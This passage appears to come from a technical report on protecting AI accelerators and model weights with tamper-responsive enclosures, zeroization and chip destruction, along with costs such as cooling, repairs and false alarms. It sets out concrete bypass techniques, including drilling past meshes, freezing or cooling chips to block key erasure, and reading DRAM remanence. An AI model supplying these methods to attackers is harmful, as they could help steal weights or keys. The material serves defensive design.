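Repairs brought the number down. The team drilled a 5-millimetre hole, big enough to hold a probe over a chip, and reconnected the electrodes with thin copper wire. Eighteen differences were still wrong, or about 62 bits. They had made things easier for themselves by repairing the inner layer before they mounted the cover. When they repaired a 0.3-millimetre hole, only eight differences were still wrong:

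8 × 3.46 ≈ 28 bits, or about 200 million candidates

A computer can try that many quickly, but a separate check on the total capacitance of each crossing still revealed both repairs. The attacker would also need to read the remaining measurements out of the device through the hole.

Reaching the circuit board through such a small hole is hard. A fine drill bit reaches only about 15 times its own diameter, so a 0.3-millimetre bit goes 4.5 millimetres deep. The cover sits 7.4 millimetres above the board, so the attacker would need a bit of about 0.5 millimetres. Probing needles have very fine tips, but the shaft behind the tip can be half a millimetre thick. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* that lasers can make holes of a few hundredths of a millimetre, which the mesh may miss. They rely on a thick casing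 and potting to keep an attacker from reaching anything useful through such a hole.

The team's X-rays showed the mesh's tracks clearly, even through the copper shield, but gave no usable information about the capacitances. A state may have better imaging equipment, so this is only weak reassurance.

### What a PUF can't do on its own

Once the device is running, its decrypted secrets sit in ordinary memory and damaging the cover doesn't erase them, so the device also needs an alarm. Immler and colleagues needed 38 milliseconds to measure the whole cover, and 384 milliseconds for the more precise measurement used at start-up. They calculated that a different circuit could make the faster measurement in under 5 milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne warn that generating a PUF key might take seconds, while some attacks require a response in about a millisecond.

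Immler and colleagues therefore don't regenerate the key while the device is running. Their monitoring circuit alternates between a quick check for cut electrodes and a capacitance measurement, and raises an alarm if a value changes too much or too fast. It also sends the protected computer a regular heartbeat signal, and the computer wipes its secrets if the signal stops. The design needs no battery, because a power failure clears the memory anyway.

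The key is also exposed while the device derives it, because the measurements and the key pass through wires and registers, where an attacker could read them with a needle or by laser voltage probing. Petrie and Aarne prefer to arrange the parts so that nobody can reach those registers without first destroying the PUF. They also consider PUFs that generate many keys, so that no key appears twice, but a device needs the same key every time to decrypt the same stored data.

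Error correction may also hide an attack. Heating the cover from 20 to 60 °C shifted some of the measured differences by as much as three of the 40 ranges. A device that corrects for such changes may also correct for the damage from a small hole. Garb and colleagues designed a code that treats the two differently, since heat changes many values a little, whereas drilling changes a few groups of them a lot. In simulations, the key still had 100 bits of security against an attacker who had drilled through the cover, but the team hasn't tested the code in a working device.

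The best reason to use a PUF enclosure for an accelerator may be to protect its identity key. An alarm circuit can't clear that key from the chip's fuses, so the key would still be there if a thief removed the chip from its enclosure. Immler and colleagues combine the cover's key with a secret inside the chip to form the device's identity. If an accelerator did the same, a thief couldn't sign attestation statements using only what was in its fuses.

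### Sensing with radio waves

A mesh has to fit closely around whatever it protects, and owners generally can't open it and seal it again. Staat and colleagues wanted something that would work in an ordinary server. They put two antennas inside a metal case, sent a signal from one to the other at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz, and recorded how strongly each arrived. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so the pattern of strengths is a fingerprint of its contents. If a is the strength at one frequency when the case was sealed and b is the strength now, the difference is

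1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

This value is 0 when the strengths are equal and close to 1 when they are very different. The system averages it over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a set threshold.

A robot lowered needles through holes in the lid to simulate probing. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. Needles were much harder to detect in a running server, because its fans turn and its parts expand as they warm. There the researchers inserted a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres. They first recorded the server in normal use and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most. Over the next ten days, while the processors switched between idling and full load, the system detected nearly all the insertions.

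One reading took about a quarter of a second with a laboratory instrument and 0.7 seconds with radio chips that cost less than $5. The prototype averaged ten readings for each decision, which took roughly 2.5 seconds with the instrument and 7 seconds with the chips. That is slow compared with a mesh, but an intruder also needs time to open a server and attach something.

The antennas barely sensed a region containing about 30 per cent of the positions the robot could reach in the server, and waves are also weak near the walls. The researchers expected the underside of the main circuit board to be open to attack unless someone redesigned the server. More antennas would improve coverage. The system also needs a battery, because the owner has to treat any loss of power as a possible intrusion.

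Petrie and Aarne point out that the tests used only metal probes. Plastic and glass disturb radio waves less, so a probe made mostly of those might be harder to detect. An attacker could also try to feed in false signals that match the fingerprint. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) add a panel inside the case that can change how it reflects the waves, so the system can check many different fingerprints, which are harder to imitate. They report that this also improved sensitivity and reliability, but note that regulations limit the use of such a wide band of frequencies.

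It may also be possible to derive a key from the radio fingerprint, as with the capacitive cover. *Enclosure-PUF*, a 2018 talk at the 35th Chaos Communication Congress, presented a system of this kind that protected a secret without circuits to detect attacks or delete data.

### A mesh that spins

In a design Götte and Scheuermann published in 2022, a fairly coarse mesh on ordinary circuit boards rotates around the protected computer, and an accelerometer on the mesh measures the outward force. If someone slows or stops the mesh, the force drops and the device erases its keys.

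Take a mesh that turns 1,000 times a minute at 10 centimetres from its axis. It moves at

2π × 0.1 m × 1,000 / 60 s ≈ 10.5 metres per second

so a gap 1 centimetre wide passes any fixed point in about a thousandth of a second. A tool pushed through the gap would hit the mesh almost immediately. To bridge a track, the attacker would need equipment that rotates with the mesh and works at about 110 times the force of gravity.

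Because the mesh rotates, a university workshop can build it without a specialist factory, and air can flow through the gaps. The weak point is the axis, where the mesh moves slowly and the protected computer's cables must pass through. The motor must also keep running during transport and power cuts, which takes a much bigger battery than a stationary mesh needs. The prototype showed that standard parts are sufficient, but there have been no drilling trials to compare with those on the capacitive cover.

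| Method | What it measures | Smallest intrusion detected | Response time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance mesh | Current through long tracks | By design, a hole of about 0.3 mm in fine meshes | Almost immediate | A matching resistor can replace a stretch of track |
| PUF cover | Tiny differences in capacitance | 0.3 mm hole in tests | 38 to 384 milliseconds per measurement | Secrets are readable while the device runs |
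| Radio sensing | Reflections inside a metal case | 0.1 mm needle in an empty box, 1 mm needle in a running server | 0.25 to 0.7 seconds per reading | Poorly covered areas |
| Rotating mesh | Broken tracks and changes in rotation | No drilling tests | About a millisecond, by calculation | The area around the axis |

Nobody in these studies protected a data-centre accelerator. Two obstacles are the heat it gives off and the size of the enclosure. A rack 0.6 metres wide, 1.2 metres deep and 2 metres high has about 8.6 square metres of surface, equal to about 440 of the capacitive covers. A larger surface has more places for a flaw, and one breach exposes every accelerator inside. Petrie and Aarne still expect large enclosures to be quicker to develop, because engineers don't have to fit them around a particular accelerator. At the other extreme, AMD's planned sensor die would protect a single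 chip.

### Getting around an intact mesh

Card terminals in shops also have tamper-responsive meshes. In 2008, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bypassed the meshes in two of the most widely used British models, both certified by Visa. They used a bent paper clip on one and a needle on the other to reach the line between the customer's card and the terminal, which carried the card details and PIN unencrypted and ran partly outside the protected area. The meshes protected the terminals' own keys and did not detect either attack.

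A designer could easily make the same mistake with accelerators by putting a mesh around each H100, which would leave the unencrypted NVLink connections outside. The enclosure has to contain every wire that carries plaintext, or the chips have to encrypt any data that leaves it.

Attackers can also bypass the enclosure by sending commands to the computer inside. Most banks that used the IBM 4758 ran IBM's banking software on it, and Anderson and Mike Bond found that a programmer with access to the host computer could make the module reveal PINs or keys with a series of permitted commands. The software labelled each key with the purpose it could serve. In one attack that Bond described in 2001, someone entrusted with part of a transport key altered that part so that the module imported a PIN key labelled as a key for ordinary data. The module would then encrypt anything with that key, including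 a customer's account number, and banks derived the customer's PIN from that result.

The 4758's vulnerability came from commands that IBM had kept for compatibility with older equipment. Its operating system had passed formal verification, and its mesh was undamaged throughout. Other HSMs had worse problems. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune used a software flaw in a Gemalto module to install their own firmware and download all its secrets.

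An accelerator in a perfect enclosure would be open to the same kind of attack if its software let an outsider export the weights or the key that decrypts them. An accelerator's software is also much larger than an HSM's, so it's harder to check.

### Evidence or response

Tamper-evident designs are cheaper. A seal, coating or layer of glitter varnish does nothing during an attack, but an inspector can see afterwards that somebody has disturbed it. It needs no battery and can't erase anything by mistake.

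Seals often fail to reveal tampering. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston and a colleague at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied 94 types of security seal, many of them used for important purposes, and defeated all 94 with quick, cheap, low-tech methods. A successful attacker either leaves the original seal looking intact or replaces it with a copy. Inspectors who know what to look for catch more attacks, but detection still depends on careful inspection, and data-centre staff with thousands of servers won't examine each seal closely.

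Petrie and Aarne argue that evidence can be enough when inspectors have access to the hardware and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately. They have in mind agreements between countries about AI training, where a cheat would have to tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators. Even a seal that an expert can beat nine times out of ten would probably expose him. For 50 accelerators, the chance of going undetected would be

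0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200.

A thief who wants model weights needs to defeat only one seal. Even if the damage alerts the owner, the weights may already have been copied, and a copy can't be recalled. An accelerator that holds weights therefore needs a tamper-responsive enclosure. Evidence of tampering is more useful before the owner has put any secrets on the machine. If a server arrives with a broken seal, the owner can stop the key server from releasing keys to it and lose only the server.

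A PUF enclosure is somewhere between the two. It doesn't have to react to an attack made while the power is off, but the device can't start properly afterwards, so the owner doesn't depend on an inspector to notice. A battery-powered alarm can be made more informative in a similar way if, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, each accelerator regularly signals that all is well and the owner investigates any that stop signalling.

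### Secret designs and open testing

Neither IBM nor Private Machines has published much about how its current enclosures detect tampering. Petrie and Aarne explain that secrecy is common in hardware security because attackers have more of an advantage there than in cryptography. A good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, but an attacker who knows where a mesh runs and what its alarm circuit tolerates can plan a way through. Without those details, the attacker has to learn them by buying and ruining several modules.

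IBM's modules are on sale, and an OC5 operation could easily afford hundreds. The enclosures' designs are not especially secret either. Immler and colleagues worked out much about IBM's and HP's enclosures from modules they had and information they found online. They also note that the payment industry's detailed test requirements, officially available only under a confidentiality agreement, can be found on the Chinese website Baidu.

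Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding and reporting flaws. The evaluations of the British card terminals were confidential, so banks and shops couldn't see that the testers had missed an attack with a paper clip. The 4758's hardware and software were described extensively in public literature. A university group attacked it for five years without breaking its enclosure, but did expose the flaws in its commands, which IBM could then fix.

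A manufacturer can publish the design and still keep some details secret from an attacker, as long as those details vary from one device to the next. GORE's layouts and the random capacitances of a PUF both vary this way, so taking one module apart doesn't reveal the details of another. A prize for outsiders who break in, like the one Raspberry Pi offered for its microcontroller, would then test the part of the design that every device shares.

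Open tests are limited because universities rarely have the equipment or time of an OC5 operation, and they usually publish attacks on small, cheap devices. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware-security, AI and policy researchers, lists protection against physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states, among the problems that still need research. To find out whether an enclosure would stop a state, an AI company would probably need a government laboratory to attack it, and the laboratory may not let the company publish the results.

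## Erasing or destroying the chip after an alarm

When an enclosure detects an intruder, the device inside must get rid of its keys and other secrets before the intruder reaches them. Deliberate erasure of this kind is called zeroization. An attacker can defeat it by working fast, but stopping the chip from erasing its secrets is often easier.

### Freezing the chip first

Ordinary digital circuits change the contents of a register only when the clock ticks. If the clock stops just after an alarm, the command to overwrite a key has no effect. The *Chypnosis* attack exploits this by suddenly lowering an FPGA's supply voltage to freeze the chip. Two published clock sensors detected that the clock had stopped, but the register still held its original data. The chip's built-in voltage sensor takes readings at intervals, so it misses a drop fast enough to finish between two of them.

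An alarm can erase a key through an asynchronous reset, which clears a register without waiting for the clock. In *Chypothermia*, Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) defeated this defense by cooling the chip. They ran a trimmed version of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, on a 28 nm FPGA. At room temperature, a sudden voltage drop triggered the sensor, which wiped the AES key. At −36 °C, the same drop left the key intact. Many modern circuits slow down in the cold, and the sensor no longer reacted before the chip stopped operating. The chip also had a temperature alarm, but it did not trigger because its threshold was −40 °C.

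With liquid nitrogen, the researchers didn't need to lower the voltage. The clocks on three chips failed between −100 and −176 °C, while the digital circuits kept their data. One chip's temperature sensor returned impossible values without setting off its alarm.

Dana and colleagues got the OpenTitan sensor working again by surrounding it with 1,500 tiny heating circuits that switch on in the cold and use about 0.3 watts. An accelerator's owner may have the simpler option of setting the alarm to go off at a higher temperature. The threshold was as low as −40 °C because chips of this type may have to work in the Arctic. A data centre never gets that cold, so an alarm set at, say, 0 °C could erase the keys long before the sensors slow down. The combined attack also required changes to the circuit board, which a good enclosure would obstruct.

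An attacker may cut the power. This clears keys from ordinary registers, but it also stops any alarm or erasure that depends on the main supply. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest backup batteries or capacitors, and possibly continuous power during shipping.

Even a successful erasure can leak information about the key. Writing zeros over a key changes only the bits that were 1, so the power the chip draws at that moment depends on how many 1s the key contained. *Chypnosis* describes overwriting the key with random values instead.

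### A short key and a large memory

A chip can clear a 256-bit register in one clock cycle, or about a nanosecond. Clearing an accelerator's HBM takes much longer. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, so even at full speed an overwrite takes

80 gigabytes / 3,350 gigabytes per second ≈ 24 milliseconds

The processor and its memory controllers have to keep working throughout. If the attacker freezes the chip after one millisecond, about 96 per cent of the memory is untouched. To finish the job after a power cut, the enclosure would need its own energy store. At the H100's maximum power, that comes to

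700 watts × 0.024 seconds ≈ 17 joules

This is a small amount of energy, but the store would have to deliver it at 700 watts.

If the HBM were encrypted, erasing one key would make all the weights in it unreadable. The H100 doesn't encrypt its HBM. Published descriptions of the B200 disagree about whether it does, and *CloakLM* is among those that say the weights stay in plaintext. An owner who isn't sure the HBM is encrypted should have the alarm clear the memory as well as the keys.

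The memory could also erase itself. *CODIC* (2021) proposes small changes to memory chips that would let them destroy their contents row by row whenever power returns, without commands from a processor that an attacker might control. This wouldn't help against an attacker who keeps the memory powered. In simulations with an 8-gigabyte module, self-erasure was about 550 times faster than having the processor overwrite everything. The comparison used a simple processor with one memory channel, so the gain for HBM, which has many channels, would probably be smaller. The changes would add about 1.1 per cent to the memory chip's area.

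### What remains after the power fails

Server memory modules and HBM both use dynamic memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as a charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory normally refreshes every cell at least every 64 milliseconds. Most cells can hold their data for much longer than that without a refresh, so some data survives a power cut, an effect called remanence.

Halderman, Schoen and colleagues found in *Lest We Remember* (2008) that DRAM kept its contents for several seconds at room temperature, even after being removed from the motherboard. Cold slows the leakage of charge, and they preserved 99.9 per cent of a chip's data for minutes by cooling it to −50 °C with a can of compressed air, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023).

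Newer memory usually forgets faster. 3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) covers 12 modules of DDR4 and DDR5, the types in today's computers, at about 18 °C. The testers filled each module with a known pattern, switched off the computer, waited, and counted the bits that had changed. When half have changed, nothing useful is left, because random guessing would do as well. These are some of the results after a normal shutdown:

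| Module | Bits changed after an immediate restart | Time until about half had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop DDR4, 4 gigabytes | 0.13% | 120 seconds |
| Desktop DDR4, 8 gigabytes, same manufacturer | 49.49% | 1 second or less |
| Laptop DDR4, 4 gigabytes | 19.46% | 5 seconds |
| Laptop DDR5 | 31.35% | 4 seconds |
| Desktop DDR5, three modules | 50% | Immediately |

The testers ran each series only once and did not cool any of the modules. Because one module was slow to lose its data, 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) advises waiting two minutes after shutting down a computer before leaving it unattended.

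Remanence endangers keys more than weights. If 0.13 per cent of bits have changed, a 256-bit key contains on average

256 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.3 wrong bits

so it often survives intact, and a thief can easily correct one or two errors. At the same rate, about one in every hundred 8-bit weights would be wrong. The small image classifier in the Wi-Fi theft experiment began to lose accuracy at a far lower error rate, although large language models may be more tolerant.

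No remanence measurements for HBM seem to have been published. HBM sits beside a hot processor, and heat makes its charge leak faster, but an attacker could cool the package. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) raises the possibility of cooling a GPU, resetting it and reading what is left in its memory. It also warns that GPU TEE designs often do not clear memory between uses.

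Clearing memory at start-up would protect HBM better than it protects server modules. A thief can move a server module to a computer that doesn't clear it, but he can't easily move an HBM stack. He would have to restart the accelerator and stop its firmware from wiping the memory, for example by causing a fault. Solder alone doesn't offer the same protection, because a low-cost machine presented in *Ice Ice Baby* (Cui, 2023) uses cold to extract data from older memory chips soldered to circuit boards. The connections inside an accelerator's package are much finer, so this is only weak evidence that a similar machine could read HBM.

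A key can also leave traces in the transistors that held it, because a transistor ages differently depending on the value it holds, and over a long time this slightly changes its speed. Dana and colleagues cite Pentimento, a 2024 attack on cloud FPGAs, as an example of how an attacker can exploit this ageing. After the owner has erased the data, the attacker runs his own program on the chip and infers the old values from small differences in delay. Overwriting the key doesn't undo the wear. A designer can prevent most of it by having the chip regularly invert the stored key, so that each cell holds a 1 about half the time and a 0 the rest. This matters for a key that stays in battery-backed memory for years, but hardly for a session key that lasts an hour.

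### Keeping a captured accelerator from running

If the owner only wants to keep the weights secret, erasing the keys and clearing the memory may be enough. The identity key in the fuses must also be destroyed, or a thief could still use it to sign attestation statements. A chip could do this by burning the remaining fuses so that every bit reads the same, but only if it was designed to. The accelerator can survive the alarm, so a false alarm does much less damage.

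Erasure doesn't stop a government that seizes a data centre from loading its own models onto the accelerators, or an attacker from removing built-in limits on what an accelerator may do. Petrie and Aarne therefore treat permanently disabling the accelerator as a separate aim. The alarm must make the accelerator unusable before the attacker can disable the protection.

The least destructive way to disable the chip is to erase something it needs to start. O'Gara and colleagues mention the boot key, which some commercial security modules already delete, and the calibration values for the chip's connections. Petrie and Aarne doubt that withholding firmware or calibration data would stop a state. If every accelerator uses the same firmware, an attacker needs only one working copy to get all of them working again, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

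Physical damage is harder to reverse:

| Method | How it works | Can owners add it to existing accelerators? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-voltage | Capacitors discharge into the chip and break its transistors | Yes, with extra circuitry | Key fuses may survive |
| Antifuses | The chip burns thousands or millions of tiny connections that stop it from working | No, they must be part of the chip's design | Years of lead time |
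| Reactive film | A thin layer on the die burns and destroys the circuits | Possibly, but it would have to fit under the cooler | Experimental |
| Small explosive charge | The blast breaks up the die | Yes, in principle | Safety, law and little testing |

Researchers have also proposed releasing acid onto the silicon and using a material that expands when heated to shatter the chip.

All these methods except antifuses can work even if the chip does not. A separate circuit with its own energy store can damage an accelerator even if the attacker has stopped the accelerator's clock. But that circuit must withstand the same attacks as the chip. Dana and colleagues note that common capacitors can lose 90 per cent of their capacitance at liquid-nitrogen temperatures. At the same voltage, they would then store only a tenth of the energy, which might not be enough to destroy the chip.

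Antifuses would be especially hard to undo because, as with Petrie's scattered security blocks, an attacker would have to make thousands of repairs with almost no mistakes. Over-voltage is quicker to introduce, but it may leave the identity key readable in the destroyed chip's fuses, so the owner should not rely on it alone to protect a key.

The amount of reliability required also depends on the aim. Suppose a state seizes 100 accelerators and the destruction mechanism works 95 per cent of the time. On average, five accelerators survive, which is too few to train a large model. But the chance that at least one survives is

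1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

and one surviving identity key may be enough to obtain the key to the weights.

### Eight trials on NVIDIA P100s

BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the write-up of a conference talk, argues that physical destruction offers a stronger guarantee than zeroization. It describes eight trials of small explosive charges on the P100, a data-centre accelerator that NVIDIA launched in 2016:

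| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| GPU destroyed, in some cases with the die reduced to powder | 4 |
| Die knocked loose | 1 |
| Die intact or not destroyed | 2 |
| Unclear or no effect | 1 |

The table doesn't support the author's conclusion that properly positioned charges can reliably destroy the important parts of a GPU. The charges destroyed the GPU in only half of the trials. That rate is a slightly unfair measure, because the author was trying different arrangements to find one that worked. But the write-up lists no arrangement more than once, so even the successful ones worked only once each. A tester would need about 300 successes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that an arrangement works at least 99 per cent of the time.

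Such charges also have a long record in industry, which is good evidence that a charge will go off when it should. The record provides little evidence about whether the blast will destroy a particular chip under a particular cooler, and the trials suggest that this is harder to achieve than reliable detonation.

A broken die may also still contain its key. An H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so if it broke into 100 equal pieces, each would be about 8 square millimetres. The fuses for a 256-bit key take up far less than one square millimetre, so they would probably survive whole on one piece. Reducing the die to powder should prevent this, but knocking it loose would not. The write-up gives no separate results for the memory stacks and leaves the connection to an advanced tamper-detection system for future work.

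The experiments required federal, state and local permits and supervision by licensed staff. A data centre with thousands of protected accelerators would have to store, install and dispose of explosives, and train everyone who handles the hardware. The devices would need containment strong enough to protect people even when the charge goes off as intended. Manufacturers would also have to get the finished units tested and classified for transport, under rules that differ between countries. The author hopes to develop a sealed unit that people could ship and handle without a licence, but building and certifying it is still future work. These obstacles make it hard to accept the write-up's claim that the approach is suitable for immediate deployment.

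## Heat, repairs, false alarms and cost

A bank's security module can stay sealed in epoxy until it fails, and the bank can then replace it. The module usually draws its power from the slot it plugs into, which supplies at most 75 watts. An AI accelerator gives off many times as much heat, costs tens of thousands of dollars, and often works on one job with thousands of others that have to stop when it stops.

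### Getting the heat out

NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne. Its successor, Rubin, is rated at 2,300 watts, 500 more than NVIDIA first planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. Rubin comes only with liquid cooling, according to 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*. The liquid flows through a cold plate, a metal block that presses against the chip. *Nvidia's direct-to-chip liquid cooling is a sustainability and a performance win* (Hale, 2026) gives the coolant's temperature as 45 °C, and Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C* says the die can easily reach 95 °C. Each layer between the die and the coolant accounts for part of this 50 °C difference.

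The boundary of an enclosure can run under the cold plate or around it. Under the cold plate, it has to let all the heat through, and each layer makes the die hotter by

heat × thickness / (conductivity × area)

Rubin's two processor dies together cover roughly 1,600 square millimetres. At 2,300 watts, with typical conductivities, three possible layers compare like this:

| Added layer | Thickness | Conductivity (watts per metre per degree) | Extra heating of the die |
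|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic, like the capacitive cover | 0.24 mm | 0.3 | About 1,150 °C |
| Heat-conducting glue | 0.01 mm | 1 | About 14 °C |
| Silicon | 0.1 mm | 100 | About 1.4 °C |

The capacitive cover that Immler and colleagues built would trap too much heat, even allowing for the copper in it. A silicon sensor die like the one AMD plans for its Versal chips looks feasible if the manufacturer can bond it without glue. A temperature rise of 14 °C would be expensive. Frore, which makes cold plates, projects from a thermal model that cooling Rubin by 10 °C could increase its output by around 15 per cent. Tom's Hardware also reports that large operators are considering removing the metal lids from their GPUs, so they are unlikely to welcome an extra layer.

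A boundary around the cold plate avoids this problem but needs openings for the coolant. If the coolant holds as much heat as water and warms by 10 degrees, one Rubin needs

2,300 / (4,200 × 10) ≈ 0.055 litres per second

With coolant moving at 1.5 metres per second, that takes a pipe about 7 millimetres wide, much wider than the 0.3-millimetre holes a fine mesh can detect. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for 227 kilowatts of liquid cooling per rack, which would need a pipe about 7 centimetres wide. Older, air-cooled accelerators need even larger openings for the same heat, because a litre of air carries less than a thousandth of the heat that a litre of water does.

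Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool. A radio sensor could check that nobody has changed the foam's shape. They think a similar layer might work in a coolant pipe. Alternatively, coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat through a metal wall to a second loop outside. That closes the hole, but the wall uses up some of the 50 degrees, and the inner loop's pump adds another part that can fail behind the seal. None of these designs has been tested.

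An attacker who controls the coolant supply can also change the chip's temperature without touching the enclosure. They could try to defeat the chip's alarms with cold, as Dana and colleagues did, so the threshold of the temperature alarm matters here too.

### Power and data cables

A Rubin on a 50-volt supply draws 46 amperes, so the enclosure needs an opening for thick copper conductors and a filter against side-channel leakage. ETS-Lindgren's shielded rack supplies only about a sixtieth of the power that a Vera Rubin rack needs.

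Optical network cables are easier to pass through a shield. Glass fibre doesn't conduct electricity, so it can run through a narrow metal tube without letting radio signals out. The copper links between accelerators are harder. NVIDIA describes its newest racks as cable-free and modular. Their trays plug straight into connectors, so an enclosure around one tray would have rows of high-speed contacts in its back wall, where an attacker could reach them.

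The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires that openings for power, ventilation and fire suppression leave no gap in a secure area's perimeter. It also calls for cables carrying traffic out of the most sensitive systems to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when the traffic is encrypted.

### Chip, board, tray, rack or room

A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in 18 trays. An owner could draw the boundary at any of these levels:

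| Boundary | What it protects | What needs encryption where it leaves | What a repair disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | Processor die and HBM | Links to the CPU and to other accelerators | One accelerator |
| Board | The same, plus voltage regulators and clock | The same links | The accelerators on that board |
| Tray | Four accelerators, two CPUs and their memory | NVLink to other trays, and the network | Four accelerators |
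| Rack | 72 accelerators and the links between them | The network to other racks and to storage | Up to 72 accelerators |
| Room | Many racks and their network | Traffic that leaves the room | Only the failed machine, but technicians work inside the boundary |

A boundary around the chip package could keep out lasers and ion beams, but an attacker could still tamper with the voltage regulators on the board. The tray is the smallest boundary in the table that would stop an interposer like the one in TEE.fail, because the smaller ones don't cover the CPU's memory.

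Smaller boundaries need more encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting one byte takes about 75 operations. At that rate, encrypting all PCIe traffic would take about 0.5 per cent of an H100's computing power, NVLink traffic about 3 per cent and HBM traffic about 11 per cent. A boundary around the processor die alone would leave the HBM outside, so HBM traffic would need to be encrypted. Dedicated circuits would do most of the encryption, so the percentages are a better guide to energy and chip area than to speed. An owner with a rack-sized enclosure could leave NVLink traffic unencrypted, but an implant inside the rack could then read it.

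An enclosure around a chip and a sealed rack around both can support each other. A focused ion beam machine could get through the chip's enclosure, but nobody could bring one to a chip inside a sealed rack. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the most sensitive systems need separation by rack, room or building.

### How often something breaks

The best public figures on failures come from large training runs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The cluster had up to 16,384 H100s, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which gives a yearly rate per accelerator of

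419 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.17

In a newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. They expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* reports 17 failures in 55 days on a much smaller cluster.

| Training run | Accelerators | Interruptions per accelerator per year |
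|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 0.17 |
| Meta's recurring job, with eight GPUs per server | About 32,000 | 0.10 |
| Smaller cluster | 504 | 0.22 |
| Meta's figure for a larger cluster | 100,000 | 0.29 |

The last figure is nearly three times the rate in Meta's recurring job, so any forecast from these numbers is rough.

Hardware caused about 78 per cent of the interruptions in both Meta runs, but many of these wouldn't require anyone to open an enclosure. In two studies cited by *Leto* (2026), restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 per cent of failures on 256 GPUs. One bad machine can also cause several interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 cases of corrupted data or numerical errors to seven servers.

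If we exclude failures that a restart fixes from Meta's rate of 0.10, between 3 and 8 per cent of accelerators fail each year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a hardware failure rate at IBM of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing the vendor's help. If that counts servers with eight GPUs each, it is equivalent to 3 to 7.5 per cent of GPUs a year, which is similar to Meta's range. The rate may rise, because accelerators keep gaining memory. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, which had less than half the memory.

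Suppose 5 per cent of accelerators need a physical repair each year. An enclosure around one accelerator would need opening about once in 20 years, by which time the chip would be long obsolete. An enclosure around a tray of four would need opening every five years, and one around a rack of 72 about every 100 days. In a room with 100 racks, technicians would be making repairs almost every day. A single-chip enclosure would probably need opening less often than this estimate, since only about a third of the interruptions in Meta's recurring job came from the GPU's own circuits, memory or thermal parts. Switches add little to the estimate for a rack. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a critical failure rate of 0.051 per cent a month for the switches that connect Alibaba's servers.

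If a repair takes a whole rack out of service for a day, including the time to reseal and test the enclosure, the owner loses 3.6 days a year, or 1 per cent of the rack's capacity. A rack that nobody can reopen loses more. After four years,

0.95⁴ ≈ 81 per cent

of its accelerators would still work, and the average loss over that time would be about 10 per cent. Petrie and Aarne compare this approach to solid-state drives, which contain spare memory to replace regions that wear out. They think it would suit NVIDIA's NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, better than Google's TPUs, which form a grid in which one dead chip disrupts the routes between the others.

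A tray that staff swap as a sealed unit looks cheaper to maintain than either kind of rack. If a tray of four accelerators spends a week in the workshop every five years, the owner loses about 0.4 per cent of its capacity. The owner needs spare trays and a secure workshop, but technicians in the data centre never have to open an enclosure.

Repairs are a security risk as well as a cost. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in rack-sized enclosures, technicians would have to open enclosures about 5,000 times a year, or 14 times a day. The owner can erase the keys before each repair, but a technician could still leave an implant inside. A state may find it easier to recruit one of those technicians than to drill through a mesh.

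### A hundred false alarms a year

Tamper sensors can also go off when nobody is tampering. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alerts could cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each of 100,000 accelerators has its own enclosure, and 0.1 per cent of the enclosures raise a false alarm in a year, the owner gets

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms a year

or one every three or four days. How much that matters depends almost entirely on what an alarm does. The table assumes that an accelerator costs $40,000 and that an hour of its time is worth $2:

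| What each false alarm does | Loss per alarm | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Erases the session keys of one accelerator, which staff then inspect for a day | About $50 | About $5,000 |
| Stops a training job on all 100,000 accelerators for 10 minutes | About $33,000 | $3.3 million |
| Destroys one accelerator | $40,000 | $4 million |
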